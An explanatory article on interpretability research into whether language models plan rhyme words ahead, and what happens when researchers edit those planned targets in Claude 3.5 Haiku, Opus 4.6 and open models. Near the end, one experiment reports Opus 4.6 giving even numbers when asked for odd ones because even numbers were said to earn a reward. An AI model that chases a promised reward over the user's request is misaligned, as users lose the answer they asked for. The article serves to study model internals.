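# Editing Planned Targets in Language Models: Does the Model Replan?

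## What is a planned target in a language model, and how is it edited?

A planned target is a word, rhyme sound or answer that a language model represents internally before the point where it would write it, and the representation affects whether the model writes it. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemma write text one small piece at a time, which doesn't require them to compute the end of a sentence in advance. But researchers have found that some models represent a word several words before writing it, and that changing the representation changes the word they write.

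In most experiments on planned targets, researchers locate the target, replace it with another without changing the prompt, and read the model's output. The words the model writes between the point of the edit and the target are more interesting than the new final word. If these intermediate words change and lead to the new ending, the model has replanned.

### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, or characters such as the line break. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats these steps to generate a whole poem.

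At each token's position, the network keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, which starts as a code for the token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Researchers call the vector the residual stream as it moves through these layers. Every component of every layer reads the stream and adds its result back in, which is why *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel through which components communicate. The numbers at any one layer and position are the model's activations there. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

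A layer has two main parts, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) and attention. The MLP works on each position separately. *Sightline* (2026) notes that in a standard transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of many heads. Each head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, then brings a weighted mix of information from these positions into the current one. It cannot use information from later positions.

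An early activation can affect a much later word through attention. Suppose that at the line break after a poem's first line, the network computes a vector that carries information about how the second line should end. Nothing later can overwrite that vector, and the computation behind each word of the second line can attend to it. The information might therefore affect the first word of the second line, only the last word, or nothing at all if no attention head uses it.

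Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, traced one such route in Gemma2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters. Throughout the second line, two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, attend to the last word of line one and the line break after it, but they strongly affect the output at only a few places, usually towards the end of the line. The researchers first edited the rhyme at the line break. They then removed the edit and set only these two heads to the values they had taken during it. In four test couplets, the two heads alone recovered between 59% and 93% of the edit's effect on the model's preference between the old wording and the new. The sample is small, but it shows a path through the model from the end of line one to words well into line two.

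### Two ways to rhyme, two kinds of planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, distinguish two ways a model can write a second line that rhymes with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." It can improvise, picking a rhyming word only when it reaches the final position, or it can plan, picking the rhyming word in advance and producing tokens that lead to it. Both methods produce a rhyming couplet, so the couplet alone doesn't show which one the model used.

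Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's team expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model released in 2024, to improvise, but found that it planned ahead when writing this couplet. Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion parameters, ended the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and Nainani and colleagues found no plan behind that line. The internal components that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step, where cues about sound and cues about compulsion ("had to grab") seem to have combined.

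There is also a case in between, and it is the reason for having two definitions of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two causal conditions:

- **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word later.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation also causes the model to write intermediate words that make the later word fit.

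A representation of a future word can cause a model to write that word without influencing the words before it. Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". By the time a model has processed "Texas", it may already have a representation of Austin. A researcher might be able to decode this representation, and deleting it might stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the only word in between is "is", which would follow "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital was, so a model that didn't know the answer could write it too.

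In "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "a" or "an", depending on whether the word after it is "accountant". Here, a representation of the later word does help the model choose the earlier one.

Other researchers define planning differently, so it is easy to confuse one paper's use of the term with another's. Maar and colleagues call any use of the target's representation in producing intermediate tokens "backward planning", and call it "successful" when those tokens make the target more likely. Nainani and colleagues suppress a candidate representation and look for three effects: the next token changes, at least one later intermediate token changes, and the target disappears from the output. They don't test whether the changed words lead to a new target. Replanning requires the stricter criterion, that the intermediate tokens make the new target more likely,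 because almost any large enough change to a network's activations will change some words.

### Finding the target

The simplest way to look for a planned target is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. Researchers run the model on many prompts, save the activations at one position and layer, and note which word the model later wrote. They train the probe to predict that word from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the activations contained information about the word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on 1,000 rhyming couplets and tested them on 200 more. At the line break, the probes predicted the coming rhyme word far better than similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text.

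A probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model isn't planning. Ma and Rui describe how the same thing could happen in a poem. If attention heads at the line break attend to the rhyme word just before it, they copy information about the word's sound into the residual stream there, and that information may go unused for the rest of the poem. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem on a different rhyme, the rhyme shifted substantially in only one of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B. Other models had strong probe results at the line break, but the replacement hardly changed their rhymes.

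Hanna and Ameisen ran a more drastic version of this check. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. In Meta's Llama-3 8B, a probe on the prompt's last token could predict which of four animals was coming, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In all the models they tested this way, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and mostly the original animal still appeared. The stories themselves also show little sign of preparation. One has "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would fit many other animals.

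A probe also finds only what its trainers thought to look for. Features offer a way to start without a guess. Individual neurons make poor units of analysis because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda therefore proposed the transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP but is much wider and has only a few units active at a time. It works in two steps. From the MLP's input *h* it computes a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero:

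*z* = *f*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

The transcoder then rebuilds the MLP's output from that list as *W*₂*z* + *b*₂. The function *f* cuts off low values, and training sets the *W*s and *b*s. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt output and activity in *z*, so that few units are active. Each unit is a feature, and its column in *W*₂ is the direction in the model's activations that is added to the stream when the feature is on. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for Qwen-3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, have 163,840 features per layer.

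Researchers label each feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes. A label might be "accountant" or "rhymes with -ayed". These labels are judgement calls, and the features themselves are not fully stable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability across training seeds among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders.

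A planned target appears as a feature for a word, active at a position where the model hasn't written that word yet. Hanna and Ameisen observe that the feature seems simply to represent the word and isn't specific to planning. Whether it works as a plan depends on how it affects later computation.

Attribution graphs are one way to trace that. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers add a correction for the transcoder's errors on the given prompt and freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a constant. The graph's nodes are features and its arrows are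 these effects, running from the prompt to the output word. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%.

The graph describes a substitute for the model, and the substitute may compute the same output in a different way. Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what information moved between positions but not why a head attended to those positions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and report that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both teams treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by editing the original model.

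### Changing the target

An edit alters the model's activations while it runs. The prompt stays as it was, and so do the model's parameters.

With a transcoder, researchers can **suppress or inject features**. They change some entries in the list *z* and add the resulting difference, *W*₂(*z*′ − *z*), to the MLP's output. Setting a feature to zero removes it, setting it to a negative value pushes the model away from it, and turning on an inactive feature injects it. Lindsey and colleagues did this with an unfinished sentence whose next word should be the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally finishes it with "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and injected California features found on a similar prompt about Oakland, the model finished it with "Sacramento".

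Edits can involve unnaturally strong activations. In another of their experiments, on synonyms and antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to inject features at six times their normal activation. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a well-known case in which Anthropic researchers held a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature at ten times its usual maximum and Claude said it was the bridge. An edit can evidently show that a feature has a causal effect and still ruin the text, so it matters whether the edited line makes sense.

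**Steering** adds a chosen direction to the activations, and it doesn't require a transcoder. Maar and colleagues built their directions from averages. For each of ten rhyme sounds they took 85 first lines of poems and recorded the activations at the same layer and the same place in every line. To steer from lines like "sick" to lines like "pain", they computed:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for "pain" lines − average activation for "sick" lines)

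Whatever the two groups share cancels out, leaving a vector that should mostly represent the rhyme. They add this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model continue. Since they change activations only at that token, any effect on the second line must reach it through attention.

**Activation patching** replaces a model's activations with ones saved from another run. Ma and Rui ran a model on a poem with one rhyme and saved the residual stream at one layer and position. They then ran it on a poem with another rhyme, overwrote the stream at the matching layer and position with the saved vector, and checked which rhyme the second line used. Repeating this layer by layer, at the last word and at the line break, shows where the saved vector changes the rhyme. A planning site is a position where changing the represented target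 changes the later word. Patching needs far less data than steering but is less precise, because the saved vector also carries everything else the first poem had at that position, including topic and grammar.

### What an edit can do to the line

Sometimes an edit has no effect, which suggests that the researchers edited the wrong place or that the model wasn't using the representation. An edit that does change the ending has three possible outcomes, which support very different conclusions.

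With forward planning alone, the model writes the same intermediate words as before and puts the new target at the end. The Texas sentence should behave this way if an edit replaces Austin with another city, because "is" fits any city.

**The intermediate words change but don't lead to the new target.** This outcome is easy to mistake for planning because the line looks rewritten. Hanna and Ameisen found it in Qwen-3 models. At the end of a couplet's first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the wording of the second line also changed. To test whether the new wording made the new rhyme more likely, they removed the last word from the old and new second lines and had the model complete each with the edit still on. The new rhyme appeared about equally often in both cases,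 so the changed wording didn't lead to the new ending any better than the original did.

**The intermediate words change and lead to the new target.** Only this outcome is replanning. After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards words ending in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Unlike the original wording, "bathed in a golden" makes "light" a very likely next word. The model may have selected these words as a means to the new ending, or they may merely have followed from a changed prediction. The result is equally compatible with both explanations.

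A single example could be luck, so Maar and colleagues also measure the effect. They delete the poem's first line, cut the last word from the second, and have the model supply a new last word without steering. Without the first line, the model has no cue to rhyme. If it still produces an "-ight" word more often than chance, the intermediate words must be leading it there.

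## What happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhyme word was swapped?

The best-known example of replanning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the word the model had represented as the ending of a rhymed line, and the model wrote a different line with a different ending. They did most of this work on one poem. The prompt was "A rhyming couplet:" followed on the next line by "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When the model picked its most likely token at every step, it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line.

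The researchers had expected the model to improvise. According to Anthropic, that would have meant two parallel paths leading to the last word, one ensuring that it made sense and the other that it rhymed. The line break would have had no special role.

### The path from "it" to "rabbit"

To trace the source of "rabbit", the team built an attribution graph backwards from that word. The path begins at "it", the last word of the first line. Features active there activate features for rhymes with "it" (the label also covers "eet" and "et"), and those activate features for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These word features are active at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. Arrows lead from the line break to features at the last position before the rhyme, which promote the output "rabbit".

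The full graph also has groups of features for the earlier sounds of possible endings, such as a group for words that contain the "ab" of "grab". One late feature makes "rabbit" less likely, though it makes the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues often saw late features like this on other prompts. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

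Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps the planned rhyme on the line break, and the team found it storing important information on punctuation and line breaks in other tasks too. For instance, when a user makes a harmful request, features for harmful requests often fire on the line break after the user's message.

"Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, which the researchers treat as a signature of planning. They argue that the model wasn't simply predicting its own future output, because it had several alternatives available and pushing it towards one changed what it wrote. The edits below do show that effect. Two active candidates are weaker evidence by themselves, since a model that was merely unsure how the line would end might also have both active.

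### Edits that could only change the ending

In the first set of edits, the text "His hunger was like a starving" was already written. The researchers changed activations at the line break and checked which endings were most likely.

The edits were strong. To suppress a feature, the team typically set it to minus ten times its normal activation. Ameisen and colleagues discuss the choice of such strengths together with the variance that a transcoder fails to explain. That variance was considerable for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% even with 30 million features.

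Lindsey and colleagues found that, without an edit, the model gave "rabbit" a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. Suppressing "rabbit" raised "habit" to 95%, even though the "habit" features hardly changed, staying at 98% of their normal activity. When the researchers suppressed both words, no ending stood out. The more likely ones included "crab, it" at 7% and "rat" at 6%.

Next they suppressed both words and injected "green", using a feature found in a separate poem. It is an ordinary feature for the word, active on "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. "Green" became the most likely ending at 17%. But "like a starving green" isn't natural English, and the model often put another word before "green". "Gremlin green" had a probability of 14% and "rat's green" 10%. So the edit could change the words leading up to the new ending, even with six words of the line already fixed.

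The team also edited the rhyme sound without directly editing the candidate words. Suppressing the features for rhymes with "it" cut the activity of "rabbit" and "habit" to under a tenth of normal. The most likely endings became "jaguar" (35%) and "cobra" (21%), which don't rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers also injected features for rhymes with "ee", the most likely endings were "chimpanzee" (42%), "flea" (10%) and "monkey" (9%). The edits changed the sound of the ending but left its meaning roughly the same, presumably because the line still contained the words "like a starving", which an animal would fit.

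The researchers made all these edits at the line break. To test whether the location mattered, they applied one edit (suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green") at different tokens, one at a time, and measured the probability that the line would end in "green". The edit had an effect only at the line break, several words before the ending. The injection is the more informative part of this test because it could in principle have worked at any token, while the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break, so there was nothing to suppress elsewhere.

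This sweep is the main evidence that the line break is the planning site, and it comes from one poem. Jacopin (2026) points this out in *Planning or Improvisation?* and objects that the experiment rests on a hand-picked feature and that the original paper gives no baseline probability to compare with the edited one. In an earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) notes that nobody has reported how often the same pattern appears across a set of poems in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Jacopin tried to repeat the sweep in small open models, edits at the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

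### The word "like"

The results so far mostly concern forward planning, because the edits changed the last word and left the model little room to change anything else. Lindsey and colleagues looked for backward planning by examining "like", the fourth word of the line.

The researchers built a second attribution graph, tracing backwards from "like" after "His hunger was". It contained the same "rabbit" features, which promote features for comparisons. These comparison features are active before phrases such as "like a" and promote the word "like". Other features in the graph respond to the approaching end of a rhyming line, or promote a prepositional phrase that ends in a noun. According to this graph, the model writes "like" partly because the "rabbit" features are already active at the line break.

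The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" at the line break and let the model continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The comparison features' activity dropped to zero.

Only "a" remains from the old wording. The comparison is gone, which makes sense because hunger can be a habit but can only be like a rabbit. "Powerful" has replaced "starving" and suits a habit better.

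The earlier edit suppressed the same word at the same strength, but with "like a starving" already written. The model's preferred ending was also "habit", which would have made the line "His hunger was like a starving habit". The two edits differ only in how much of the line the model still had to write. When it could choose the words before the ending, it chose ones that led to "habit" more naturally. This one line of one poem is an example of replanning as defined above.

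Lindsey and colleagues call this working backwards from a goal, and write that models use such representations "to select for goal-maximizing behavior". The experiment supports the more modest claim that the "rabbit" features cause the model to write words that suit "rabbit", but it doesn't show whether "rabbit" is a goal.

### Rewriting the whole line

In the most informative experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model only the first line, made the edit at the line break, and had the model write the whole second line. This time they sampled from the model's probabilities, so the lines varied, and they repeated the process 500 times per condition to estimate how often each final word came up.

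| Edit at the line break | Common final words | A sample line |
|---|---|---|
| None | "habit" 34%, "it" 34%, "rabbit" 22% | His love for veggies was quite a habit |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "it" 44%, "habit" 26%, "rabbit" 2% | His hunger was a constant habit |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "it" 30%, others around 1% each | delighted that the soil had sent a gift |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | "green" 73%, "sheen" 3%, "red" 2% | evaded the farmer, so youthful and green |
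| Suppress rhymes with "it" | "blabber" 5%, "grabber" 4%, "bar" 3% | Now he was full, no need to blabber |
| Suppress rhymes with "it", inject rhymes with "ee" | "glee" 14%, "see" 5% | Then munched it chewing with glee |

The first row shows that, without intervention, the model ended the couplet in "rabbit" about a fifth of the time. Both "habit" and lines that repeat "it", such as "A tasty treat, he was gonna stab it", were more common. The 81% for "rabbit" in the earlier experiment applies only once the model has written "like a starving".

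Suppressing "rabbit" almost eliminated it as an ending, but "habit" also became less common, falling from 34% to 26%. That drop is unlikely to be chance with 500 samples per condition. Lines ending in "it" made up much of the difference. Anthropic tells the public that when the researchers subtract the "rabbit" part, Claude writes a new line ending in "habit". That is true of the line that begins "His hunger was", but of the lines the model wrote from scratch, about one in four ended in "habit".

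The edit also didn't stop the model from using the word "rabbit" elsewhere, as in one line from this condition, "The rabbit knew he really craved it". This is only one line, but it suggests that the edit affected "rabbit" as an ending more than rabbits as a topic.

The "green" edit had by far the clearest result. "Green" isn't among the common endings of the unedited lines, but it ended 73% of the edited lines. The unedited line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" is about appetite, while the edited line "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green" is about an escape and shares no words with it. "Green" is an adjective there, meaning inexperienced, and a noun in another sample, "freeing it from the garden's green". If the edit had simply forced "green" onto the end of whatever the model was going to write, the sentences wouldn't fit the word in both roles.

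The injected feature evidently made the model write about green things in general, besides making "green" the ending, and this probably accounts for part of the 73%. The paper prints four lines from this condition that missed the target and ended in "sheen" or "red", and all four still contain "green". One is "delighted by its orange-green sheen", and another has the carrot looking "green and not red". A line about green things will sometimes end in "green" for that reason alone, though this can't easily account for the whole 73%.

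The edits also changed the openings of the lines in a way not obviously connected to the ending. With both words suppressed, all six sample lines start in lower case with a word beginning "de": "delighted" (twice), "debating", "delicious", "delightful" and "debated". With "green" injected, all six samples start in lower case and three of them start with "de". None of the six unedited samples starts in lower case or with "de". The change is probably a side effect of pushing features to minus ten times their normal value, and it isn't preparation for a rhyme. So a changed word in an edited line doesn't necessarily lead to the new ending.

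The rhyme edits were less decisive when the model was free to write the whole line. With the "it" rhyme suppressed, no ending got above 5%, and the leading ones were "blabber" and "grabber". Both contain the "ab" of "grab", which may have taken over once "it" was suppressed. This fits the attribution graph, which has separate features for the "ab" sound. After the researchers injected the "ee" sound, all the listed endings had it, but "glee" led with only 14%. A sound allows many more endings than a word does, so the results were bound to be more spread out.

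### Twenty-five other poems

To test whether the effect extended beyond the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "green" and "rabbit" while the model completed a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They may have counted the two words separately, since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number but 35 out of 50 is exactly 70%. The paper prints four poems as examples of success.

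| First line ends in | Original second line | "Rabbit" injected | "Green" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | Illuminating the peaceful night | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
| fall | Nature's symphony, enchanting us all | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| delight | Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |
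| Claude | Whose responses were never flawed | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

In the first poem, the original line and the "rabbit" version both open with "Illuminating the". The original continues with "peaceful night", while the edited line continues with "path of a lone white", which needs a noun after it and suits an animal. The "green" version drops this opening and moves the scene to a meadow, so that "verdant green" fits.

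The poem about boxes of books has the most elaborate preparation for the swapped-in word. In the edited line, the pages "hop and bounce", an unusual description of pages that sets up "rabbit" five words later. The line reaches its target in twelve words instead of the original seven, losing the couplet's rhythm to fit "rabbit" in.

Other lines reach the target word more simply. Three of the four "green" lines join it to another adjective with "and" ("wet and green", "vibrant and green", "helpful and green"), and the carrot poem has "youthful and green". Two of the "rabbit" lines end with "like a rabbit". These endings are grammatical, but the words before them don't always make them likely. "The meadow's verdant" makes "green" a very likely next word, but "tried to be helpful and" could continue with hundreds of adjectives, most of which would describe a chatbot better. A few lines picked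 out by eye can't show how often the new wording makes the new ending more likely, and the 70% success rate is based only on the last word.

One of the listed successes doesn't meet the stated rule, because the poem about rain ends in "hare" when "rabbit" is injected. If the researchers counted it towards the 70%, they were judging by meaning rather than by the exact word; otherwise, it doesn't belong among the examples. Taken at face value, "like a timid hare" suggests that the injected feature represented the idea of the animal and that the model still had some choice in what to call it.

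All four original lines rhyme with their first lines, or nearly do, but none of the eight edited lines does. In the carrot poem, "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it" either, and Anthropic describes the new line as sensible but no longer rhyming. The model wrote towards the injected word even though that word broke the rhyme, and this matters for whether the rewriting counts as pursuing a goal. Editing "rabbit" alone is different, because "habit" was already a candidate and keeps the rhyme.

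### How far the results reach

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may have lacked features for some planned words, in which case planning is more common than they could see, or that the model may not always plan. The test on 25 poems doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because injecting "green" at the line break supplies a target whether or not the model already had one there. A success shows that the model can use a target in that position, but not that it normally forms one.

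The carrot couplet is also a selected case, taken from the roughly one quarter of prompts for which the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight. They call their examples "existence proofs", meaning that the mechanism operates in some contexts, and say the selection is undoubtedly biased by the limits of their tools. In their favour, they chose the feature labels and groupings before they measured what the edits did.

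A less obvious limit concerns what the edits can confirm. Since the transcoder's features are cross-layer, the researchers must choose a range of layers in which to make the edit. Ameisen and colleagues describe their method, constrained patching, in roughly these steps:

1. They take the MLP outputs from an unedited run and change the edited feature's contribution at every layer in the range.
2. They hold the MLP outputs in that range at the changed values, without recalculating them.
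3. They run the model onwards from the last layer of the range and see what happens.

Because of the second step, the edit can't set off a chain of effects inside the range. A feature there can respond only to the edit's direct effect, which the attribution graph already contains. The graph and the experiment must therefore agree on such features, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the validation is trivial in some cases. Some of the figures for internal activity may be of this kind. For example, suppressing the "it" rhyme cuts the "rabbit" features to a tenth of their activity, but how much this confirms depends on which layers the features are in.

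Past the end of the range, the graph's predictions can fail. Mechanisms that the graph missed may outweigh the predicted effect, or a chain of several steps in the graph may not exist in the real model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the method by making matching edits in the real model and in the substitute model that the graphs describe. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

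They also kept the attention patterns fixed during their edits, using the values from an unedited run. If a planned word normally exerts some of its influence by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to, neither these edits nor the graphs capture that part.

None of this affects the text the model wrote. The method doesn't guarantee that a line will end in "green", or that "like a starving" will become "a powerful". The researchers regard effects on the model's output as their most important validation. The rewritten lines are better evidence of replanning than the graph or the measurements of internal activity, although nearly all of the lines reported in detail come from a single couplet.

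## Do other editing methods give the same result in later Claude models?

Anthropic researchers have since changed planned rhymes in two later Claude models, using tools that don't rely on a transcoder. Both times the new ending appeared and an earlier word changed too, but the rest of the line stayed the same in the published examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, produced an entirely new line when it wrote towards "green".

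### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model than Haiku. Their tool, the natural language autoencoder, has two parts, both of which start out as copies of the model under study:

- **The verbalizer** turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector, and the researchers insert the activation into that prompt where a token's vector would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
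- **The reconstructor** turns text into an activation. It reads the passages and outputs a vector that should be as close as possible to the original.

The researchers train the two parts together to minimize the reconstruction error, ‖*h* − reconstruction‖², where *h* is the original activation. The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, so the researchers use reconstruction error as a proxy. The trained autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The one for Opus 4.6 recovers less than those for two smaller Claude models.

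A description can be false even when the round trip is good. At the line break of the carrot couplet, every passage of the description mentions a rabbit, and some also mention "habit", Haiku's other candidate. But the description also quotes text that isn't in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and put little trust in single details.

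The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could guess a planned target that the activation doesn't contain. If an activation encoded only that the text was a rhyme about a carrot ending in "grab it", the verbalizer could still guess "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences are possible in principle, and their warm-up training may encourage them. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained both parts on summaries by another Claude model. Their prompt for those summaries, which they say "deliberately leads the witness", asked the model to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next words.

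So the description is a reason to suspect that Opus 4.6 plans "rabbit", and the researchers needed an edit to test it.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

They made the edit by rewriting the description:

1. They took the description of the activation at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout.
2. They ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other: Δ = reconstruction(edited) − reconstruction(original).
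3. They added a rescaled Δ to the model's activation at the line break, in a single layer, and let the model write the second line.

The rescaling works like this:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing Δ by its length leaves only its direction, and α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation's. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. The subtraction also cancels any reconstruction error that affects both descriptions equally.

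At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. The researchers put the overall success rate at roughly 50%. According to their appendix, fewer than 80% of completions ended in either word, because some of the text had partly degenerated. One completion included "that of a mouse. (Slightly humorous context intended)" and another "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

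Their example of a successful edit is a cleaner line:

| | Second line |
|---|---|
| Without the edit | His hunger was like a starving rabbit |
| With the edit | His hunger was like a ferocious mouse |

Of the six words before the ending, only "starving" changed, and its replacement, "ferocious", doesn't lead to "mouse". After "like a ferocious", most readers would expect a lion or a bear. "Starving" would have suited the new ending at least as well, since a mouse can starve as easily as a rabbit can. "Ferocious mouse" may be a joke, since the description of the activation kept predicting a humorous ending, but a joke like this works because the earlier words suggest a different ending. The researchers were also sampling, so the adjective would probably have varied between lines even without an edit.

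This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 can't replan. The edit replaced one animal with another, and "His hunger was like a" suits both. Opus 4.6 therefore didn't need to drop the comparison, whereas Haiku did when its ending changed to "habit". The lines ending in "house" would make a better test, because hunger isn't much like a house.

The edit also broke the rhyme. "Mouse" and "house" rhyme with each other but not with "grab it", so Opus 4.6 wrote towards a word that didn't fit the couplet, as Haiku did with "green".

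### Why only half the time?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the partial success. They edited a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the planned word may matter most at a different layer. Or the model may spread the plan over several tokens, so that editing only the line break leaves some of it intact. Or the reconstructor may have lost part of the plan.

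In an experiment in the appendix, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, scaled to the original length, instead of nudging the activation in its direction. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an autoencoder for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. This fits the idea that the Opus edit was at the wrong layer. But the two experiments also used different models, and the reconstructor for Opus was less accurate, so we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

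A more serious doubt is that the edit may not have changed a plan at all. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might just make "mouse" more likely everywhere. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, and "that of a mouse in a house of a cat" seems to be an example, since both injected words appear and neither is at the end.

An experiment on a different task had a better control. The researchers told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number, and it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation increased odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't name the answer, so it must have worked by changing what the model represented about the reward. This makes it more plausible that the "mouse" edit did more than change the probability of one word,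 but the experiment didn't test rhyming.

### Swapping "fight" for "light"

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, doesn't need a second model to describe the first. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a tiny change to an activation would alter the model's output, both at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. For each layer ℓ, they compute:

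*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the stream at the end of the network, at the same token or any later one. The average covers many tokens in 1,000 short texts. A Jacobian from a single text would mix the model's general tendency to write a word with how it was using the word in that text. Averaging leaves mostly the general tendency.

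The researchers then combine this table with the model's last step, which turns the final stream into a score for every token. This gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. Pushing an activation along the "fight" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "fight" at some point from there on. The lens can also rank words by how strongly an activation points towards them.

The Jacobian lens is suitable for rhymes because it includes later tokens. An older method, the logit lens, applies the last scoring step directly to an intermediate activation. On a set of poetry prompts, the Jacobian lens recovered the planned word much more reliably than the logit lens. The tuned lens, which researchers train to match the model's next-token predictions, recovered almost nothing. At the end of a line, a method designed to find the next token is unlikely to find a word that comes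 much later.

To edit a planned word, the researchers exchange two coordinates:

*c* = *V*†*h*

*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

*V* holds the directions for the old and new words. Its pseudoinverse, *V*†, gives *c*, the amounts of each direction in the activation, and σ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" would have 1 of "fight" and 5 of "light" after the swap, and everything outside those two directions would stay the same. The swap is much gentler than setting Haiku's features to minus ten times their normal value. The activation determines the size of the edit, so there is no α to tune, although the researchers sometimes double the strength.

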